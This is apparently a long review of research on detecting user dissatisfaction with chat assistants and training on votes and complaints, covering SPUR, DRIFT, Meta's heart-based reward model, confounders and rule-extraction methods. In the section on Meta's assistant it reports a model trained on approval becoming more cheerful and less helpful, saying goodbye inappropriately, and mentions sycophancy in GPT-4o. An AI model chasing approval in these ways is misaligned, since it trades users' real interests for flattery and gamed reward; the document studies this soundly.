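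The researchers then gave the task to GPT-4o-mini. On short excerpts that ended in feedback, the model found 69% of the feedback. On full conversations it found only 36%, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Its overall accuracy was 41.6%, whereas flagging every message would have scored 67%, because about two thirds of the messages in this test contained feedback. In another test, the model also had to tell positive feedback from negative, and only 30% of the messages it labelled negative were negative. The results are somewhat inconsistent across tests, so these figures are rough.

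GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and current models would probably do better. But Liu and colleagues used this detector to choose the examples for their training experiments, which means many of the examples it classified as complaints may not have been complaints.

### Learning the signs from votes

A fixed list of complaint types may not suit every product. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the list from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Its method, SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), has three steps.

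First, GPT-4 reads each conversation together with its vote and names up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Next, it condenses these notes into two checklists of ten items, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction. The notes are too long to read at once, so it works through them in batches and carries the latest checklist forward into each new batch. Finally, GPT-4 applies the checklists to conversations without votes. For each item it decides whether the conversation shows the behaviour and, if so, scores from 1 to 10 how much this is likely to affect the user's satisfaction. Absent items score 0. The overall score is

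$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i - \sum_{j=1}^{10} d_j$$

where $s_i$ and $d_j$ are the scores for the satisfaction and dissatisfaction items. It can run from −100 to 100. In an invented case, a user corrects the assistant (8), repeats the question (5) and finally says thanks (3), so the conversation scores 3 − 13 = −10.

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, using 0.8% of them to learn the checklists. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct, was 75.4. GPT-4 without the checklists scored 68.3. A simple statistical model that used a numerical summary of each conversation scored 73.3, so SPUR's main advantage is that people can read its checklists. An off-the-shelf reward model scored only 52.7, perhaps because such models learn from annotators rather than from the person in the conversation.

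The checklists did not transfer well between products. On three datasets of task-focused conversations, such as booking and film recommendation, learning a new checklist raised F1 by 9% to 21% over using Copilot's. Inaccurate information caused much of the dissatisfaction with Copilot, while users of the booking system were more often unhappy because it took too little initiative or made them settle for something they didn't want.

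Microsoft also ran two simplified classifiers, one for thanks and one for complaints, on a week of live Copilot traffic. Users gave more of their positive feedback through the thumbs buttons and more of their negative feedback in words, so a developer who counts only thumbs will miss a lot of dissatisfaction. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) has since used the SPUR score to measure user experience, and Microsoft Research's *RUBICON* has extended SPUR to programmers' conversations with an AI assistant.

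SPUR's accuracy figures measure how well it predicts the vote, not whether it finds the right reason for it. Some of its items, such as thanks and negative feedback, are signs of the user's mood and could follow from almost any cause. GPT-4 is also given the vote when it names the signs, so it may identify displeasure in a message it would otherwise have classified as neutral.

*Exploring User Dissatisfaction* (Mahato, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for detecting dissatisfaction with a smartphone assistant and fixing its causes. One model flags conversations with dissatisfied users, and a group of other models sorts these by cause. The developers then generate extra training examples for each kind of failure. Five causes covered about 62% of the flagged conversations. The share of tasks that the assistant completed rose from 83.1% to 92.6% between June 2022 and March 2024,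 though other improvements made in that time may explain part of the increase. Phone assistants are also an easy case, because it is usually clear whether they completed a task such as setting an alarm.

### Dissatisfaction that users do not put into words

Most studies of complaints rely on what an outsider can see in the text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) instead used labels from users, who marked the responses that dissatisfied them in their own ChatGPT conversations. The task was to identify the user messages that came immediately after such a response, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages in the English data.

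The researchers had each method rank the messages from most to least suspicious and measured the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as one works down the list. A random ranking would score 17.8%.

| Method | Response only | Next message only | Next message and the user's previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier (BERT-small) | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
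| GPT-5.1 without examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| Outlier detector using OpenAI's text embeddings | 26.2% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

All of these scores are only slightly above chance. The small classifier scored hardly any higher with the user's reaction than with the response alone. GPT-5.1 scored higher with the reaction, but still below the small classifier, which had been trained on labelled examples.

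The outlier detector, which flags unusual messages, improved a lot when it was also given the user's earlier messages. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an Instagram biography for a watch shop, gets one, and replies "SHORTER", which means little by itself. The detector was worse at identifying users who repeat themselves, such as one who asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then "5 more", and was dissatisfied in between.

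A visible correction can also suggest dissatisfaction that the user didn't report. A Japanese user asked about a programme on terrestrial television, received information about a different broadcast, and replied that no, they meant the one on air now. The user had not marked the response as dissatisfying, though any scheme of complaint types would count the reply as a complaint with a correction. The advantage of seeing the previous message also disappeared in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, although those datasets were tiny (the Spanish one had six conversations) and the researchers could not train a detector on them.

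### Does the complaint help to write a better answer?

Detecting and interpreting a complaint is useful only if the assistant can learn from it. Liu and colleagues first tested this on old exchanges. From each collection, they took 1,000 exchanges in which the detector had found negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new answers to each request, one given only the original request and the other also given the old answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the two new answers.

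The answers that used the complaint won less than half of their comparisons. On LMSYS they won 48% when the reward model was given the complaint and 19% when it was given only the original request. On WildChat the figures were 44% and 9%. The lower figures are partly an effect of the test. If someone asks for a recipe and later asks for a vegan one, a vegan recipe looks like an odd reply to the first message. The higher figures are more surprising, because the reward model had been given the complaint, which showed what the user wanted.

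Next, the researchers trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each run. They tested the trained models on two benchmarks, both scored by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for the benchmark. The researchers also used 500 of WildBench's 1,024 questions, which come from real users and are about five times as long on average. The results for training on WildChat were as follows.

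| Training examples | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new answers from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, new answers from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, new answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

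Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst of any trained model on WildBench. With LMSYS data, using the complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench scores but not Mistral's, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how clearly people state what they want. MT-Bench questions are short, so guessing at unstated wishes may help. WildBench requests tend to spell everything out, and a model that has learned to add what earlier users complained about may stop following the instructions it is given. That is plausible, but the noisy detector could also have contributed.

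They also tried KTO, which doesn't use the reasons for feedback. It makes responses that drew praise more likely and responses that drew complaints less likely, much as training on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral improved on most tests, but far less than when it was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

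### Planting errors to see what feedback is worth

Real complaints are hard to study because nobody knows for certain what was wrong with the response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by creating the faults themselves. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They then had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error into each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a deletion turned a database command that removes inactive accounts into one that removes all accounts. Human annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and judged 92% of those to be clearly wrong.

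Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three versions of a user's reaction to each error. One gave the fix ("You forgot to import json"), one named only the problem ("Seems like a step is missing"), and one indicated only that the answer was bad ("Nope"). A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers with or without a reaction. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the correct fix as a reference to check whether the error was gone. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.81).

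| What the model received | Errors fixed, large model | Gain in points | Errors fixed, small model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | | 49.2% | |
| The bare fact that something is wrong | 89.7% | 3 | 59.5% | 10 |
| The problem | 92.8% | 6 | 65.9% | 17 |
| The full fix | 95.6% | 9 | 80.8% | 32 |

The large model gained fewer points because it had fewer errors left to fix. The two models' gains were much more similar as a share of the errors each missed without feedback. The full fix removed about two thirds of those errors for the large model and slightly less for the small one. The bare fact removed about a quarter for the large model and about a fifth for the small one.

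"Nope" is about as informative as a thumbs-down, so this experiment comes close to measuring how much an unexplained downvote helps a model correct its answer. The test is favourable because every answer contained an error and every complaint was justified, while real users also downvote slow answers and unwelcome facts. Even so, telling the model only that it was wrong did not always help. When the error was a reversed cause and effect, the large model fixed 79.6% of errors after being told it was wrong, compared with 84.8% after no feedback. The difference may be chance, since there were only about 100 questions of each type, or the model may have changed something that had been right.

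Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 complaints from real chats. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less reliable because the checking model's agreement with human annotators was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.24).

### Why AI judges miss the improvement

Liu and colleagues found that answers written with the help of a complaint lose to answers written without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got a similar result from the same kind of comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time without the answer key, chose the large model's unaided revisions in 37.8% of cases and the revisions that used feedback in 27.2%, although those that used feedback had fixed more errors.

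A judge may have good reason to prefer the unaided version if both versions fixed the error. So the researchers looked only at the 205 cases in which the revision with feedback removed the planted error and the unaided one did not. The judge picked the corrected answer 54.6% of the time. In the real chats it did so only 34% of the time, though the same doubt applies about which answers were correct.

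The judge can recognise these errors when the answers differ in little else. When it compared the original answers with the altered ones, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It does worse when the answers also differ in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, such as better formatting, and the judge seems to have rewarded those changes and overlooked the error.

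A judge is also more likely to miss an error that it could not have found alone. When the large model judged pairs of the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates feedback with an AI judge, because feedback is most valuable when the model cannot find the error alone, which is also when the judge is least accurate.

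The effect isn't universal. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 80.8% of such cases for the small model and 95.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. A judge much stronger than the model it assesses seems to choose reasonably well, but a company training its best model doesn't have a stronger judge.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison of rewritten answers, a reward model preferred the answers written from scratch, but these findings make that preference weak evidence that those answers were better. The training results are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, and the models trained on complaints mostly did well on one and badly on the other, so a general bias against feedback cannot explain the difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, though they expect their findings to carry over. Complaints can clearly help a model fix the answer they refer to, but it is unclear whether training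 on them improves its answers to later users.

### Training on dissatisfied turns

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained on dissatisfaction in a different way and improved results on WildBench. It used WildFeedback, a set of ChatGPT conversations already labelled with SPUR. The researchers built their method around dissatisfaction because it appeared in about 12% of the conversations, while satisfaction appeared in about 5%.

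DRIFT trains on pairs of responses. The rejected response $y^-$ is the one that displeased the user, and the chosen response $y^+$ is a new one from the model in training. The training method, direct preference optimisation, works without a separate reward model and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

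Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss falls as the policy makes the chosen response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the reference model does. After each round, the improved model writes new chosen responses. If a model wrote both responses, the two would tend to become alike, and the two halves of the update would cancel. The researchers argue that using a real disliked response prevents this because it stays different from the chosen one.

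After two rounds on the full dataset, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on WildBench rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. On AlpacaEval 2, which has an AI judge compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Some of that gain came from longer answers, since the win rate corrected for length rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%.

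The content of users' complaints seems to have mattered very little to DRIFT's results. In the main experiment, the model saw the complaint and an instruction to improve when it wrote the chosen response. When the researchers left out both, the smaller model still reached 51.0 on WildBench. DRIFT thus works almost as well when it uses the complaint only as a sign of disapproval, like a thumbs-down.

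The training may work without the users' disapproval. The researchers repeated it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the responses and no real user had complained, and the gains on WildBench were similar. The disliked responses in WildFeedback also came from older versions of ChatGPT, and training a newer model away from them might improve it whether or not anyone had objected to them. A run that used randomly chosen ChatGPT responses as the rejected ones would show how much the users' disapproval contributes.

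### When the user votes and leaves

Many users press thumbs-down and close the window, leaving the developer with only the request, the response and the earlier conversation. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can infer from these. In Chinese conversations about planning tasks such as trips and recipes, 90 users rated a total of 6,474 responses from 1 to 5. A language model then had to identify the responses rated 3 or lower without seeing how the user had reacted.

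With general instructions about quality, the small model used as the judge had an F1 score of only 0.17 to 0.27 on dissatisfied turns, and a SPUR-style checklist raised it to 0.30. The score rose to 0.37 when the model also had a summary of the same user's earlier ratings, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person. One user may want a short recommendation where another expects detailed steps, and a judge can't tell from the response alone which of them is reading it. Using a larger model helped little. On a subset of 20 users, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.416, compared with 0.405 for the small model.

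A downvote makes the task easier in one respect, because the developer already knows the user was unhappy and only has to find the reason. The planted-error experiment suggests that a capable model is good at finding the reason when the response contains an error. But in the invented example from the first section, only 15 of every 100 downvoted responses contain an error, and a model that searched all 100 would probably also find something to correct in the other 85.

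A suspected factual error is easier to confirm than a suspected mismatch with what the user wanted, because somebody can check the fact without the user's help. If the person who asked for a pasta recipe had pressed thumbs-down and left, a model could guess that the recipe was too long, took too much time to cook or contained meat, and each guess would fit the conversation equally well. Without the message "It should be vegan" to identify the reason, the model could only rank its guesses by how often other people have had the same complaint.

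## Learning general rules from many votes

One thumbs-down on a pasta recipe could have many causes, but a thousand thumbs-downs on recipes may have something in common. If users downvote recipes with a long introduction twice as often as recipes without one, then when another recipe with a long introduction is downvoted, a reasonable first guess is that the introduction was the cause. A reward model finds patterns like this automatically, but it also picks up patterns that have nothing to do with why people voted.

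### Fitting a reward model to yes-or-no votes

A reward model for votes is usually a language model with a different last layer. Han and colleagues took Meta's Llama 3 8B and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number $z$. A standard formula turns this number into the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ that the user will give the response a heart. The model reads the conversation and the response together, so in principle it can learn that a response suits one conversation and not another.

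Training reduces the cross-entropy loss given in the first section. For each example, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - s$, where $s$ is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of a heart, so $p = 0.1$. The slope is then $-0.9$ for each response with a heart, which raises $z$, and $0.1$ for each response without one, which lowers $z$. These slopes cancel out when one in ten responses of that kind gets a heart, so the model ends up predicting the real share.

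This works badly on raw data, because a million ordinary examples would include only about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues oversampled hearts until they made up 10% of the million training examples. Oversampling multiplies the odds of a heart by

$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999} \approx 111$$

A response with a true chance of 0.1% now looks like one with a 10% chance, and a true chance of 0.2% looks like 18%. The order of the responses stays the same, which is enough to pick the best of several candidates. A developer who wants the real probability can divide the predicted odds by 111 and convert the result back to a probability.

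Han and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. If one picks a response with a heart and one without at random, the model gives the first a higher score about 85% of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations, so this may overstate how well the model judges responses. It helps to split the model's raw output into two parts:

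$$z(x,y) = a(x) + b(x,y)$$

Here $a(x)$ is how readily users give hearts in conversation $x$ regardless of what the assistant writes, and $b(x,y)$ is what the response $y$ adds. A model that only recognised cheerful conversations could do well on the test but would be useless for training an assistant, because $a(x)$ is the same for every response the assistant could give. Comparing two responses in the same conversation cancels $a(x)$, as the first section explained, but a single vote still includes it.

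To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Han and colleagues took a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had chosen between two answers, and randomly discarded one answer from each pair. They labelled the remaining answer 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

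That result is encouraging, but the test is easier than the real problem because real users are much more likely to react in some conversations than in others. In the test, a random draw decided which answer stayed, so every question had the same chance of ending up with a 1 or a 0.

Peng, Qi and colleagues also trained a reward model without pairs. In *WildReward*, they extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat and trained the model on them by ordinal regression, which predicts a place on an ordered scale instead of a yes or no.

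### What Meta's assistant learned from hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts after checking which reactions were associated with users returning to the Meta AI chatbot. A ten-point increase in a user's ratio of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. This was their only analysis of thumbs-downs. They trained the reward model entirely on hearts, so their results are only indirect evidence about downvotes.

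The reward model turned out to be good at forecasting. Han and colleagues had ten versions of the assistant, none trained directly to earn hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts that it had produced in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. (Ten versions is a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.8 to 0.99.)

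A developer could use such a model to block a release that users will like less. Han and colleagues recommend doing so only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the heart model mainly measured positive tone and was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

Next, they used the heart model as a reward to train three versions of a larger assistant, Llama 3 70B. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied. Each version received at least a million live prompts.

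| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with baseline | Average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Over a million prompts, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, so the gain could be close to zero. Using a reward model trained on annotators' choices, Han and colleagues measured a drop in helpfulness of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one.

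Reading the responses showed that the assistant had earned the extra hearts by becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while the length of its responses hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Training on approval can cause other problems. The heart model sometimes penalised valid refusals, and OpenAI suspects that its use of thumbs ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

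The strangest change was that the assistant kept saying goodbye. In one sample, a version trained on hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version said "bye" turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question.

This happened because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Users often give a heart as they leave, which is also when the assistant often says goodbye. The heart and the goodbye both resulted from a satisfied user leaving, so the goodbye did not cause the heart.

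The reward model could read the earlier conversation, so it had the information to work out whether a user was leaving. But ordinary chat logs probably contain few cases of an assistant saying goodbye to a user who has just said hello, so the model had very little data from which to learn that such goodbyes are unwelcome. Han and colleagues kept the weight on hearts low. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

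A reward model for downvotes could make the same kind of mistake in reverse. Assistants tend to apologise when the user is already annoyed, so apologies may attract more downvotes than other responses. An assistant trained on those votes might learn to stop apologising.

### When a confounder reverses the lesson

The user's departure is a confounder, a factor that affects both the kind of response given and the chance of a vote, creating a misleading link between them. In Meta's case it made a neutral habit look good, but a confounder can also make the better of two habits look worse.

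Suppose an assistant works in two languages, and its users downvote more often in language B, perhaps because it writes B less well. It gives 10,000 detailed answers and 10,000 brief ones, but 90% of the detailed answers are in B and 90% of the brief ones are in A. With invented downvote rates, the totals are:

| | Language A | Language B | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 460 of 10,000 (4.6%) |
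| Brief answers | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 260 of 10,000 (2.6%) |

Detailed answers draw fewer downvotes in each language but more overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. The last column mostly reflects differences between users of A and users of B, so we can learn little from it about how detail affects downvotes.

To remove the effect of language, one works out what would happen if every answer were detailed, using the rate in each language and that language's share of all answers:

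$$P(d \mid \text{all detailed}) = 1\% \times 0.5 + 5\% \times 0.5 = 3\%$$

$$P(d \mid \text{all brief}) = 2\% \times 0.5 + 8\% \times 0.5 = 5\%$$

The current rate is 3.6%, or 720 downvotes on 20,000 answers. Making every answer brief would raise it to 5%, although a developer who looked at the last column would expect it to fall to 2.6%.

A reward model would probably avoid this mistake, because it can distinguish the languages from the text and learn the four rates separately. But suppose A and B are two versions of the app, and B crashes more often and also instructs the assistant to give longer answers. If the log doesn't record the version, the reward model can learn only from the last column, and it will favour brief answers.

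Recording the confounder is not always enough either. If every answer in B were detailed, nobody could tell from the votes how users of B feel about brief answers, and the reward model would have to extrapolate from A. This is much like the problem with Meta's goodbyes.

Adjusting for everything in the log can mislead, because some of it is an effect of the response. Suppose detailed answers take longer to appear and users dislike waiting. Comparing only answers that took equally long would hide the dissatisfaction that detail causes by making users wait. Language is safe to adjust for because the user chooses it before the assistant answers.

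*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that approval depends on more than the response. The researchers asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The prompts came from Reddit posts, and some were neutral while others were politically or emotionally charged. Responses to charged prompts received significantly lower approval than responses to neutral prompts on the same issues.

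If an assistant hedges more when a question is charged, its hedged answers will get extra downvotes even if hedging is the best response to such questions, which could easily mislead a developer. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the same eight kinds of response to every prompt and randomly choosing which one each participant saw. Votes on a deployed assistant usually aren't collected this way.

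Approval also depended on who was rating. The default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama received more approval on average from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side. A reward model that doesn't know the user's views learns the average opinion of the people who vote, so its score for the same response could change if more conservatives voted. But when an answer gave a short paragraph to each side, approval differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% below the approval people gave an answer that took their own side.

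### Sorting and clustering the downvotes

A reward model's score does not show that "bye" helped produce it. Han and colleagues identified what their model had learned by running a sentiment classifier and reading examples, a method they admit does not scale. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to turn votes into statements people can read and check.

The obvious way to learn general rules from many votes is to sort the downvoted responses into types and count them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* did this for the 283 downvoted comments on its paper-reviewing website. A language model read the reviewed paper and the comments, and had to put each comment into one of six categories that the researchers had written in advance. This takes little effort, but it finds only the causes on the list, which in this case had no category for comments that annoyed readers by being rude or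 repetitive.

The result, that 38.5% of the comments were false alarms, is also hard to interpret without a comparison. What a developer wants to know is whether users downvote false alarms more often than other comments, and for that one needs the share of false alarms among all comments:

$$\frac{P(\text{downvote} \mid \text{false alarm})}{P(\text{downvote})} = \frac{P(\text{false alarm} \mid \text{downvote})}{P(\text{false alarm})}$$

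The website showed users 27,587 comments, but the researchers sorted only the downvoted ones, of which 38.5% were false alarms. The share of false alarms among all comments is therefore unknown, and so is whether users downvoted them unusually often. Users downvoted false alarms almost four times as often as the average comment if 10% of all comments were false alarms, but only at the average rate if 38.5% were.

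They did make this kind of comparison in another part of the paper, to learn how AI reviewers differ from human ones. They converted each comment into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), used a standard algorithm to group the embeddings into ten clusters, and merged these by hand into five topics. Humans had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about broad matters such as novelty. The same procedure would work for downvotes, and nobody would have to think of the topics beforehand. A cluster that contains 1% of all responses but 5% of the downvoted ones deserves a closer look.

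The website also had a button for marking a comment as resolved, but this signal can be as ambiguous as a vote. Users marked 24% of upvoted comments as resolved, but 41% of downvoted ones. The researchers suspect that people were also using the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

### Asking a language model for the rules

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model write the categories. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and train a model to follow them. The inverse method starts from people's choices between two responses and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce those choices. A language model reads sample pairs and proposes reasons for each choice, such as a preference for concise answers. An algorithm clusters similar proposals and keeps one from each cluster. The method then tests the remaining principles on the data and drops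 those that predict the choices badly.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested such lists on three datasets of people's choices, using six language models. Given up to 30 principles, a language model correctly predicted 64.5% of choices not used to write the list, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is a modest score, and some of it may be due to the language model rather than the principles. Clifford and colleagues checked this by replacing the model's judgement with a simple count. Each principle counted as a vote for one of the two responses or as an abstention, and the response with more votes became the prediction. This method predicted 60.7% of the choices. The language model and the count agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, although both used the same list. If one principle favours accuracy and another favours brevity,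 the list does not specify which takes priority, so the result depends on how the language model weighs them.

Different models can interpret even a single principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. A model asked the same question twice gave the same answer 80.5% of the time.

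Clifford and colleagues improved the lists by dropping weak principles early and having a model rewrite borderline ones after seeing examples where they had failed. The simple count then predicted 64.6% of people's choices and the language model 65.5%, and the two methods agreed on 78.4% of pairs. The rewritten principles seem clearer, since the simple count can now use them nearly as well as the language model can. Both methods still get about a third of the choices wrong.

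With the original principles, the count matched 69.5% of the choices in the training data but 60.7% of new ones. A developer who judged a list of complaints by how well it explained the votes it came from would overestimate how well it explains new votes.

### Finding features without asking for reasons

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first identify how responses differ and use people's choices only at the end. For each pair of responses, they subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from a few active features. It had 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what they have in common, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard descriptions that fail to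 predict where the feature appears in other pairs.

Finally, they estimate how much each feature affects the chance that people choose a response:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

In this formula, $z_j$ is how much more the first response shows feature $j$ than the second does, $\ell$ is the difference in their lengths, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of the feature. Including $\ell$ keeps the effect of length from being counted as the effect of a feature that is common in long responses. Separating the languages in the invented example served the same purpose.

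The features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did. To check that the features reflected people's real reasons, Movva and colleagues used 5,000 choices for which annotators had written an explanation. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched a feature active in that pair. It also found a match for 33.3% of explanations when given randomly chosen inactive features, so some of the matches must be coincidence.

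Across seven datasets, the preferences the method found depended heavily on who voted and where. Reddit users preferred responses with slang and jokes, while annotators in two datasets built for training assistants disliked them. On LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, Markdown formatting raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and the strongest preference was against refusals. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses with paragraphs instead of bullet points did much worse. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs, so a single rule learned from everybody's choices would be wrong for them.

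In the same dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and concluded that these responses probably lost because sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. Indifference to the environment seemed a less likely reason, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could wrongly learn to mark down the subject in general, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

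Movva and colleagues note that their features are correlations and may not be what people reacted to. This matters less for predicting what an assistant will learn, because a reward model also learns from correlations. To find out why users were unhappy, someone still has to read the examples, as the researchers did with sustainability.

The method can also find only preferences about things that vary between responses. If an assistant's answers are all long, votes cannot show that users would like shorter ones. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. So the method is best at finding preferences about style and subject, and it would probably miss factual errors, which a developer would most want to know about.

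Both this method and Inverse Constitutional AI rely on people comparing two responses to the same request, so neither applies directly to single thumbs-downs. Movva and colleagues found over one and a half times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did, including some undesirable ones on LMArena that it missed.

A developer can also inspect the reward model instead of the votes. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model and uses GPT-4o to describe the texts that activate each feature. Among the features associated with human approval, one responded to structured analysis, such as calculations and programming, and another to ethical matters, such as privacy and respect. A similar inspection of Meta's heart model might have revealed a feature for farewells before the assistant started using them.

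### Correcting the reward model during training

Some researchers try to correct the votes' biases within the reward model, so that a developer doesn't have to find each bad lesson by hand. Missing votes are one source of bias, because data like Meta's record every missing heart as a 0. *ImplicitRM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method for such data. The conference version, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, calls the data "positive-unlabeled", because a click or an upvote marks some responses as good but no signal marks any as bad.

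In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues deal with mistaken votes and with some people being more likely to vote than others. They use propensity weighting for the second problem, as recommender systems do. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks.

The effect of mistaken votes is easy to work out if their rate is known. Suppose users press thumbs-down by accident on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of the responses they have no complaint about, and fail to press it on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of those they mean to downvote. If $q$ is the downvote rate that the developer sees, the intended rate is

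$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon_0}{1 - \varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_1}$$

With an accident rate of 0.3% and no missed presses, observed rates of 0.5% and 1% correspond to intended rates of about 0.2% and 0.7%. The second kind of response is therefore about three and a half times as unpopular as the first, although its observed rate is only twice as high. Accidents that are equally common for all kinds of response don't change their order, just as random clicks don't change the order of search results. But accidents can reverse the order if they are more common for one kind of response, for example because users scrolling through long answers on a phone tend to touch the button.

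None of these corrections shows what users were reacting to. Even if the data showed whether each message got a heart, satisfied users would still give hearts as they left, so goodbyes would still look better than they are.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* addresses this by training a reward model on people's choices between two examples of an agent's behaviour, together with a sentence explaining each choice. The method converts each explanation into a direction in the embedding space, then trains the model to score behaviour along that direction and give less weight to anything unrelated to it. If a user had explained a heart with "thanks for listening to me", the model would credit the sympathetic part of the message and not the "bye" at the end.

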